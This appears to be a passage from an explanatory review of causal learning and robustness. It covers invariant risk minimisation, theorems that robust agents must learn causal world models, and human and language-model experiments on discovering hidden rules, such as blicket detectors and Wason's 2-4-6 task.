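Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed how many training settings invariant risk minimization can need. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere and others vary with the setting. For linear features, the method succeeds if there are more training settings than varying features. Otherwise it relies on the varying ones. Fifty varying features would need 51 settings, and a picture may well contain more than fifty such features. For nonlinear features, they constructed a predictor that looks almost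 ideal throughout training but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in any setting that is different enough.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure in a much simpler problem, with one bit for the digit and one for the colour. The digit agreed with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour agreed with it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. The table shows half the average squared error, which is the measure they used.

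| Method | First training setting | Second training setting | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal invariant predictor, digit only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical invariant risk minimisation, linear form | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical form did worse than ordinary training in the situation it was meant for, because it checks only whether scaling all predictions together would help. The predictor it found is slightly too confident when the digit and colour agree, and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in both training settings, so the penalty is zero even though the predictor uses colour. Kamath and colleagues proved that this can happen even with unlimited data and infinitely many training settings.

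Tests on larger problems were also disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven collections of images, testing each network on a setting left out of its training. When they tuned the methods using only the training settings, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, invariant risk minimisation 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%.

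Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results for the coloured digits, averaged over all three choices of test setting, help explain the earlier success. When they tuned both methods on data from the training settings, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they tuned on data from the test setting, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation can find the right solution, but an agent that has never seen the new setting may have no way to recognise it.

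### Where these methods stand now

Ordinary training remains hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists later benchmarks with the same result and cites a 2024 analysis which concluded that, under common assumptions, no method can fundamentally improve on ordinary training. Most methods of this kind were built for classifying images or tables. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) is one of the papers now adapting the idea to language models.

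Some researchers argue that benchmarks understate the harm done by spurious patterns. On many benchmarks, models that do better under the training conditions also do better in new settings, which suggests that these patterns matter little. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this happens because the benchmarks don't include the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that widely used benchmarks contain coherent groups of examples, hidden by the averages, for which better performance in training did not mean better performance in the new setting.

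This criticism weakens the case for ordinary training more than it supports the alternatives. The coloured digits do contain a harmful shift, yet invariant risk minimisation gained nothing on them without using the test data. An agent that already has meaningful variables can rely on the guarantee of invariant causal prediction if the method's assumptions hold. No comparable guarantee exists for learning the variables from raw data with only a few settings.

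### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

These methods use invariance to try to find causes. Other research examines what an agent must know if it already copes with change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision, which doesn't affect its environment, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Someone intervenes on the environment's variables, tells the agent what the intervention is, and lets it decide without further training. The agent's regret is how much lower its average payoff is than that of the best possible policy.

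"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent makes the best decision under every change to its environment, its decisions determine the causal graph of everything that affects its payoff, along with all the probabilities in that graph. The changes must include mixtures, in which chance decides between several interventions. The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent's decision switches.

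The grill can illustrate the argument. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether the flame is lit, without seeing the grill. An outsider who doesn't know how the grill works tells the agent that someone will light the flame directly with probability q, and otherwise just turn the gas on. If p is the chance of a flame when someone turns the gas on, the total chance of a flame is

q + (1 − q)p.

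Suppose an outsider guarantees a flame with probability q and otherwise leaves the igniter alone, in which case a flame appears with probability p. The total probability of a flame is q + (1 − q)p, and the agent should bet on a flame once this exceeds one half. The outsider raises q slowly from zero and sees the agent switch to betting on a flame at q = 1/11. Setting the total to one half and solving gives p = 0.45. This is correct, because the igniter works half the time and, when it works, lights the gas nine times in ten.

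The outsider repeats this with the gas turned off. The agent switches at q = 1/2, so p is zero, and the gas must affect the flame. Finally, the outsider offers bets in which someone swaps the meat for cooked or raw meat instead of touching the gas. The agent switches at about q = 0.35 in both cases, so the meat doesn't affect the flame. The outsider has learned the direction of these effects only by watching bets, but can't learn from them how the flame affects the meat, because the agent's payoff doesn't depend on the meat.

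An outsider can learn only an approximate model from an imperfect agent. If the agent's regret is never more than 0.04 on a bet that wins or loses 1 unit, it may switch when the chance of a flame is anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, and the outsider's estimate of p will lie between about 0.44 and 0.46. Richens and Everitt prove that such errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and that the outsider may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret. A few finely balanced environments are exceptions. If a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but not its average, the agent can ignore that variable without increasing its regret.

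### Agents that act on their environment

Most agents affect the things they care about, unlike an agent that only bets on a grill. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the result to such agents, for example a robot in an industrial plant that uses tools, moves around and transforms products. They give an algorithm for extracting the causal model from an optimal agent's decisions. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent provides enough information to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

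Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent sees the full state of an environment whose rules never change and in which it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They prove that its policy then determines the probability P of every transition, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

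√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again depends on finding where the agent's choice switches. An outsider gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, the agent might have to predict whether an action will work more than k times in 100 attempts or at most k times. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome. If its choice switches at about k = 30, the action works about 30% of the time.

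With goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.07 for a transition with a probability of one half. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need such a model if it pursues only goals it can reach in a single step. It has to know which action is best for each immediate goal, but its choices don't reveal how likely that action is to work.

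### What the theorems do and don't establish

The theorems describe what a successful agent must know, but they don't explain how it could learn it. In the grill example, the outsider told the agent about each change. Richens and Everitt note that their result also covers an agent that must work out the change itself, as long as its regret is still low. But an agent that can't see the grill can't discover that someone has turned the gas on, so it couldn't keep its regret low. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent can plan when it isn't told about the change, by assigning probabilities to the possible changes as well as to the possible states. That agent starts with a causal model of its environment, which is what a robust agent must end up with according to the theorems.

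The results place a limit on learning. For instance, an agent that has only records of the gas, the flame and the meat can't tell whether the flame affects the meat or the meat affects the flame. If someone forces the flame on, the meat will be cooked on 90% of evenings in the first case and 36% in the second. An agent that has to bet at even odds on whether the meat will be cooked will make the wrong bet in one of the two cases, and no training method can fix this using the same records.

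The theorems show that an outsider could work out a model from a robust agent's decisions, not that the agent must have something like a causal graph inside it. A huge table listing the best decision for every possible change would also meet the conditions. The model that Richens and colleagues recover is a list of transition probabilities, which gives the result of each action but doesn't directly specify which parts of the state affect which others. Kori and Russo point out that if an agent learns such probabilities from data, they describe the effects of actions only when those actions count as experiments.

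Good performance in a few new settings also does not establish that the agent has a causal model. The first theorem requires success under every mixture of interventions, far more than any practical test includes. Ghosh and colleagues tested their models on seven altered versions of the training environment. An explicit causal graph made no difference when only the policies of the other agents had changed, and helped most when the combined state of the agents had shifted. A test that changed only the policies would not have distinguished the models with the graph from those without it.

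### Checking a finished model

An agent can still check its model by using it to predict the results of interventions and what happens in settings it didn't use to build the model. Held-out data from the same conditions can't replace this check. The table shows the average squared errors of two models built from setting 1 in the earlier example. One predicts Y from X1 alone, and the other uses X1 and X2 with slopes of 0.5 each.

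| Test | X1 only | X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| New data from setting 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise in X2 rises to a variance of 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Someone sets X1 to 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Someone sets X2 to 10 | 1 | 26.25 |

The model that uses both variables does better on held-out data from setting 1 and under an intervention on X1. Only a change to X2 itself reveals the problem. The agent should therefore list the arrows and assumptions that its decisions rely on and, for each one, find a test whose result would differ if it were wrong. If nobody will ever disturb X2 and its sensor is reliable, the model with both variables is better for prediction.

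The agent should write down its predictions before it sees the results, and compare them with those of a simple baseline, such as a model that predicts no change. It should also set aside whole settings for testing, instead of random observations from every setting, because a thousand readings from one new setting are only one test of whether the model works in new settings. A model that is no better than the baseline will still beat it in one new setting half the time, and in all of five new settings about once in 32 attempts.

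*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) also recommends testing in several settings, and advises against starting from a network already trained on other labelled images, because those images may already include the supposedly new conditions. The agent should then check the results separately for each setting and for recognisable groups of cases within it, since an average can hide a complete failure in one of them.

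*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) notes how hard it is to validate a causal graph with the data at hand, and welcomes the growing use of empirical checks. But passing these checks shows only that the model works under the kinds of change they included. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that nobody can test in advance whether what held across the training settings will hold in the next one. Once it starts using the model, the agent should therefore keep comparing its predictions with what happens.

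The scientists in the sensor world could run a demanding test of their glider model by adding one more sensor. Their records from A and B support the rule that B often fires 100 steps after A, but only the glider model also predicts when a sensor elsewhere would fire. If the scientists place a sensor C on the same diagonal, 40 cells beyond A, it should often fire 160 steps after A, though somewhat less often than B fires after 100, because a glider has further to go and there is more debris it could hit. If C fired after 130 steps instead, the scientists would know that they had the wrong object or the wrong path, even though their forecasts for B were still just as accurate.

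## How well people and AI systems do the task

Psychologists and economists use small artificial environments to test how well people separate real patterns from spurious ones. The researchers set the rules, so they know which patterns are real and can score every answer. Computer scientists now give language models many of the same tasks.

### Learning from a table of observations

Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, gave 230 students at the University of California, San Diego records of 11 imaginary machines. Each machine had a red light, a blue light and a sound, each of which could be on or off. For each machine, a student saw a table of 27 trials and could type notes. Later, with the notes but not the table, the student predicted from the lights whether there would be a sound, 27 times per machine. The researchers said only that the lights and sounds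 might or might not be related. They picked one prediction at random and paid $25 if it was right.

The students were right 71% of the time on average. Random guesses would have been right half the time, and the best rule for each machine 81% of the time. But the sound was on in about 62% of trials, so a student could have scored about 62% by ignoring the lights and always predicting a sound. The students improved on that score by about half as much as the best rule would have.

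Comparing two types of machine shows how a spurious correlation affected the students. In both, the sound depends on the red light, and seeing the blue light doesn't help predict the sound for someone who can see the red one. In the first type, the blue light is unrelated to everything else. In the second, it tends to match the red light, so it also correlates with the sound. The researchers used each student's predictions to infer which lights the student relied on.

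| Blue light | How often linked quantities match | Students who used the blue light | Students who ignored the red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 90% | 11% | 25% |
| Unrelated | 80% | 13% | 30% |
| Tends to match red | 90% | 24% | 17% |
| Tends to match red | 80% | 32% | 22% |

The blue light misled about 12% of students when it was unrelated to the sound and 28% when it was correlated with it. In the correlated case, the students it misled lost only 9 or 10 percentage points of accuracy, because the blue light usually agreed with the red one. Students who missed the real pattern by ignoring the red light lost more, between 21 and 31 points.

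Differences between students accounted for 96% of the variation in how often they made the best prediction, far more than differences between machines did. A student who ignored the red light on a less noisy machine had a 67% chance of doing so again on the noisier version. Two students who had studied the same table made opposite predictions 28% of the time. Students differed partly because only about half of them tried to summarise in their notes the patterns they would need later.

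Some students had learned more than their ordinary predictions showed. Seventy of them answered extra questions in which the red light was hidden. About a quarter of these, roughly 17 students, had used the best rule on all four machines in the table. On machines where the blue light tended to match the red one, they were 79 percentage points more likely to predict a sound when the blue light was on than when it was off. On machines where the lights didn't tend to match, the difference was only 15 points. These students used the blue light as a substitute when the red one was hidden, although they had ignored it when they could see the red one. Someone who understood conditional independence would do the same, but the sample is small.

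### Wason's number task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason let people choose what to observe next, which students studying a table can't do. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes his experiment. The 29 participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted. They had up to 45 minutes, and could announce a rule at any time and continue if it was wrong.

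The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" both times. More tests that fit the guess will never reveal the mistake, but 1-2-3 would, because it breaks the guessed rule and still gets a "yes". Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 eventually found the correct one.

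Wason counted how often people tested numbers that did not fit their current guess. People whose first announced answer was right had run 1.79 such tests for every test that fitted their guess, compared with 0.24 for those whose answer was wrong. Psychologists call it confirmation bias when people look for evidence that supports a belief instead of evidence that could refute it.

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied that testing cases you expect to fit isn't necessarily a bias. Such a test can refute a guess if the real rule is narrower than the guess. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers that go up by two and stay below 20", then 20-22-24 would have got a "no". But Wason's rule was broader than almost any rule people would think of first, and when the real rule is broader than the guess, a test that fits the guess can't expose the error.

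The better kind of test depends on how the guess and the truth overlap. Suppose an agent with 1,000 sensors guesses that ten particular sensors lie on a glider's path. Ten sensors do lie on the path, but only five of them are on the agent's list. Checking a sensor on the list has a 50% chance of revealing a mistake, while checking one of the other 990 has about a 0.5% chance. When most things in an environment are unconnected, checking expected positives usually finds errors faster. An agent should look elsewhere mainly when its guess might be too narrow.

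### Blicket detectors and children

Much of the research on how people learn causes by acting uses a blicket detector, a machine that lights up or plays music when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and what rule the machine follows. The rule can be disjunctive, meaning any one blicket switches the machine on, or conjunctive, meaning all the blickets must be on the machine together.

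Suppose objects A and B switch a machine on together. A might be enough alone, or B might, or the machine might need both. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which preschool children readily inferred that a machine needed two objects when the evidence supported this, while adults who saw the same kind of evidence tended to assume that one was enough. Researchers have found this weakness in adults across cultures and income levels.

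One explanation is that adults have stronger expectations about what kind of rule a machine is likely to follow. Psychologists call such an expectation an overhypothesis. Like an agent's choice of code in the description-length methods, it speeds up learning when it is right but can hide the true rule when it is wrong. Children also learn better when they design their own tests. The adults in these earlier experiments had only watched a fixed series of demonstrations, so they may have done poorly because they couldn't choose what to test.

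### Exploring, watching and proposing

Samiei and colleagues tested this with 306 adults aged 22 to 35. They used an on-screen machine with four objects, two of which were "nexioms", a new word that nobody could associate with earlier blicket research. The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 102:

- Explorers tested any combinations they liked and stopped when they were ready.
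- Observers each watched the tests and results of one explorer.
- Proposers chose tests of their own but saw the results of an explorer's tests.

In each group, half of the participants had a machine that needed both nexioms, and the other half had a machine that needed only one. The table shows the results for machines that needed both.

| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
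|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

The researchers offered two possible rules at the end, so a random guess would be right half the time. Four objects make 16 possible sets, including the empty one, so a set chosen at random would be right about 6% of the time.

Explorers and observers saw the same evidence, so the 24-point gap must come from how they used it. An explorer can choose a test that bears on the possibilities they have in mind, while an observer may be wondering about something the next test doesn't address.

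The proposers also planned tests, but did worse than people who only watched. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning isn't enough unless people see the results of the tests they chose. The 12% may understate how much planning helps, because a proposer who mistook another person's results for answers to their own tests would have had false evidence. That can be worse than having no say in the tests.

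Explorers still had more trouble with the rule that required both nexioms. Under that rule, 34 of the 51 explorers got both the rule and the objects right, compared with 48 of 51 when either nexiom was enough. Explorers also ran more tests when both were required, averaging 9.6 instead of 6.4.

Trying each object alone and then each set of three, eight tests in all, would always have been enough. If either nexiom works alone, the first four tests find both. If neither does, a set of three fails only when the missing object is a nexiom. The 34 successful explorers ran 11.2 tests on average, which implies that the 17 unsuccessful ones ran only about six. Many of them probably stopped too soon, perhaps because they were confident in a wrong answer.

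### Language models with the same machine

The researchers also gave the explorers' task to six language models, with 24 trials for each rule. A trial counted as solved only if the model got both the rule and the objects right.

| | Machine needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Human explorers | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
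| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average explorer on both rules. When it solved the harder one, it used 10.4 tests on average, slightly fewer than people who solved it. Samiei and colleagues defined the "top" humans on that rule as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. They stress that even strong models fell short of this group. The 24 trials also give less evidence than 24 separate problems would, because they use six pairs of objects four times each, with the models' randomness set to zero.

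All six models did worse when the machine needed both objects, as adults do. Language models may have picked up the adult expectation from their training text. The task also contributes, because a successful test with two objects leaves more possibilities open than a successful test with one. When the models gave wrong answers about the objects, they usually misclassified only one of the four.

### Confirmation bias in language models

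Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's task into a game for language models. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, it states its current guess, proposes three new numbers and learns whether they fit. The starting numbers always fit at least four rules. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have their largest number in the middle, include both positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of 3. Each model played 80 games. To check whether the proposed numbers fitted the model's guess, the researchers had a language model translate the guess into a short program and ran it on those numbers.

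Every model ran more tests that fitted its guess than tests that went against it. For every 100 tests that fitted, models ran between 14 and 72 that went against the guess. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Models that tested against their guesses more often tended to find more rules, but capability may confound this correlation, since a more capable model could both choose better tests and reason better about the results.

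One comparison supports that suspicion. The researchers ran three Qwen3 models with and without a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. For the largest model, the reasoning mode raised success from 33% to 41%. Its confirmation bias also got worse by this measure, as it ran 0.14 tests against its guess for each test that fitted it, down from 0.50 without the reasoning mode.

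Changing the prompt is closer to an experiment. The researchers tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. The first is an instruction to take a property of the model's last example and construct an example with the opposite property. The second is an instruction to find two rules at once, one for numbers that fit and one for numbers that don't.

Jhaveri and colleagues report that these prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures match only the six runs in reasoning mode. The study's "eleven models" are eight models, three of which the researchers tested in both modes. Across all eleven runs, success rose from about 32% to 41% with the first prompt and 37% with the second. In the five runs without reasoning mode, the second prompt lowered success from 19% to 13%.

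A prompt also changes more than the choice of tests, so it may break Woodward's condition that an intervention affects the outcome only through the variable of interest. Most of the reasoning models wrote more per turn after the new prompts, in one case twice as much, and the extra reasoning might explain part of the gain. QwQ-32B wrote less with the first prompt and still improved from 50% to 59%. But it tested against its guesses barely more often than before, and the gain of seven games in 80 could be luck.

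The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on tests that models had proposed under the first prompt. Without the prompt, the trained models did better than before on new number rules and on a blicket task. The smallest model also got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With up to five more attempts at each competition problem it got wrong, it solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% before training. The largest model went from 73% to 80%, which could easily be chance.

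### When the hidden rule changes

The rule stays the same in all of these tasks. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, studied a blicket machine whose rule changes without warning. Their agents, built at the company Amigo AI, all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain model never made a mistake with a fixed rule of either kind.

In the hardest version of the changing task, the machine needs objects A and B for a set number of activations, and then needs C, D and E instead. The researchers compared the plain model with two extended agents. One follows a four-stage plan in which it tests single objects, tests combinations, reviews its hypotheses and verifies its answer. The other follows the same plan and also has monitors, which use a smaller model to check for signs that the agent's assumptions have failed, such as a reliable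 rule that has stopped working. If the signs are strong enough, the monitor adds a stage to the plan and prompts the agent to investigate.

| | Plain model | Plan | Plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in all 50 games | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Games where the agent answered just after the change, before seeing any sign of it | 14% | 28% | 6% |
| Right answers in games where the agent saw a result under the new rule | 73% | 94% | 95% |

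Alderete and colleagues rely mainly on the last row, and conclude that the plan improves reasoning while the monitors stop the agent from answering too soon. They adopted this measure only after early runs had shown how often agents stopped at exactly the wrong moment. It also has a selection problem, because the plan affects how long an agent keeps testing, so the last row compares the agents on different sets of games. The first row covers every game and shows no gain from the plan without the monitors, but it gives full credit to an agent that answers before the rule changes, which the plain model did in 13 games and the others in three or four.

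Neither the plan nor the monitors helped when the right objects switched on the machine only 70% of the time. The plain model and the agent with a plan each answered correctly in 77% of games, and the agent with monitors in 73%. The monitors often detected that the machine was unreliable, but the agent didn't make good use of the warning. The right pair of objects would fail four times in a row less than 1% of the time, so repeating a test a few times should usually have shown whether a pair was right. The monitors also brought no clear gain when the order of the objects mattered. The plain model solved 20% of those games and the agent with monitors 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

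The researchers had also written the monitors in advance, one for each kind of surprise they planned to test and one for a general lack of progress. The agent therefore only had to choose among ideas its designers had supplied, whereas a scientist in an unknown environment would have to come up with the idea that a rule might change.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that other people wrote. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained this way can learn not only correlations but also how to experiment.

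In one experiment, an agent was trained to copy an expert in simulated systems of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph each time. The expert set every variable in turn, watched what happened to the others, and then chose the action that would most raise a particular variable. In the training systems, D never affected E, directly or indirectly. In the test systems, D was an important cause of E, and the agent had to discover this through its own experiments. The agent came close to the best possible score, and its choices matched the best ones more often than those of simple strategies, such as choosing the variable most strongly correlated with the target.

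In another test the system had ten variables, and a signal showed the agent which five were relevant. The agent experimented on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination in training.

Unlike the expert who could see the hidden coin, this one had no information about each system beyond its recorded experiments, so the learner had what it needed to choose as the expert did. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar point about text: the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence when someone reads about them, and the text that language models are trained on describes a great many experiments.

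The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In each puzzle, colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and the model had to change objects to find out which feature mattered. It first saw four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, then a puzzle in which the third mattered. It could solve the new puzzle only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it was most reliable with both. The environments were small and simple, with few possible experiments, and the researchers had selected examples that worked well for the two familiar features.

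### Does a causal model help a language-model agent?

An agent that has the right causal graph still has to use it. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027), a conference paper that appeared in October 2026, compared several kinds of world model, or model that predicts what will follow from an action. One kind predicts from the usual sequence of events. Song and Cai's own system, CausalCompose, builds a causal graph from changes in one part of the environment that reliably follow actions in another. Before the agent acts, the system checks whether the action's prerequisites hold and what effects the graph implies.

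The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, and in two customer-service settings from a benchmark called τ-bench.

| World model | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| Usual sequence of events | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| True causal graph | 43% | 52% | 24% |
| CausalCompose | 50% | 55% | 39% |

In ALFWorld, the agent completed only one more of the 134 tasks with the true graph than with no world model. In one test on τ-bench, reminding the agent of its current goal raised its success rate with the true graph from 45% to 75%. An agent can therefore be given correct causal knowledge and fail to apply it.

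CausalCompose did best in all three settings, but it combines a causal graph with checks on the agent's actions, so the graph may not explain all of its advantage. In ALFWorld, its eight-point lead over an agent with no world model is also small enough to be due to chance. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

Their simulations give a clearer result because they could control the confounding. With no hidden common cause, a model trained on sequences of events predicted the effects of interventions about as well as a model with the true causal graph, with average squared errors of 0.043 and 0.040. With a strong hidden cause, the sequence model's error rose to 16.3, while the other model's stayed at 0.040. Causal knowledge therefore matters most when confounding is strong, and an ordinary benchmark may contain little confounding.

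### ARC-AGI-3

Most of the models in these laboratory studies, such as GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than the best models of late 2026. Results have changed quickly on ARC-AGI-3, for example, a test that puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions. The agent has to work out how each environment behaves and what the goal is from its own actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%.

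By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both scores, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that some of its failures on the standard setup came from how the test connected the model to the environment.

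To get scores like these, an agent has to learn what its actions do in an environment it hasn't seen before, which it can't do by reciting causal facts from its training data. The scores are therefore strong evidence that current models can explore an environment, work out how it behaves and use what they learn to reach a goal. Even claims made only months earlier that AI agents lack this ability need fresh evidence from current models.

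A high score is weaker evidence of whether an agent can tell causes from coincidences when it can't act freely, such as when it has only a table of old observations. It also falls far short of meeting the condition in the theorems on robust agents.

The score also reflects how well an agent reaches its goals, so a false belief lowers the score only if it gets in the agent's way. An agent might believe that a blue tile unlocks a door and always touch the tile before opening the door. If the tile lies on the shortest route to the door, the agent will do as well as one that knows the tile does nothing. A tester could tell the two agents apart by moving the tile to the far side of the room and seeing which one still goes to touch it.
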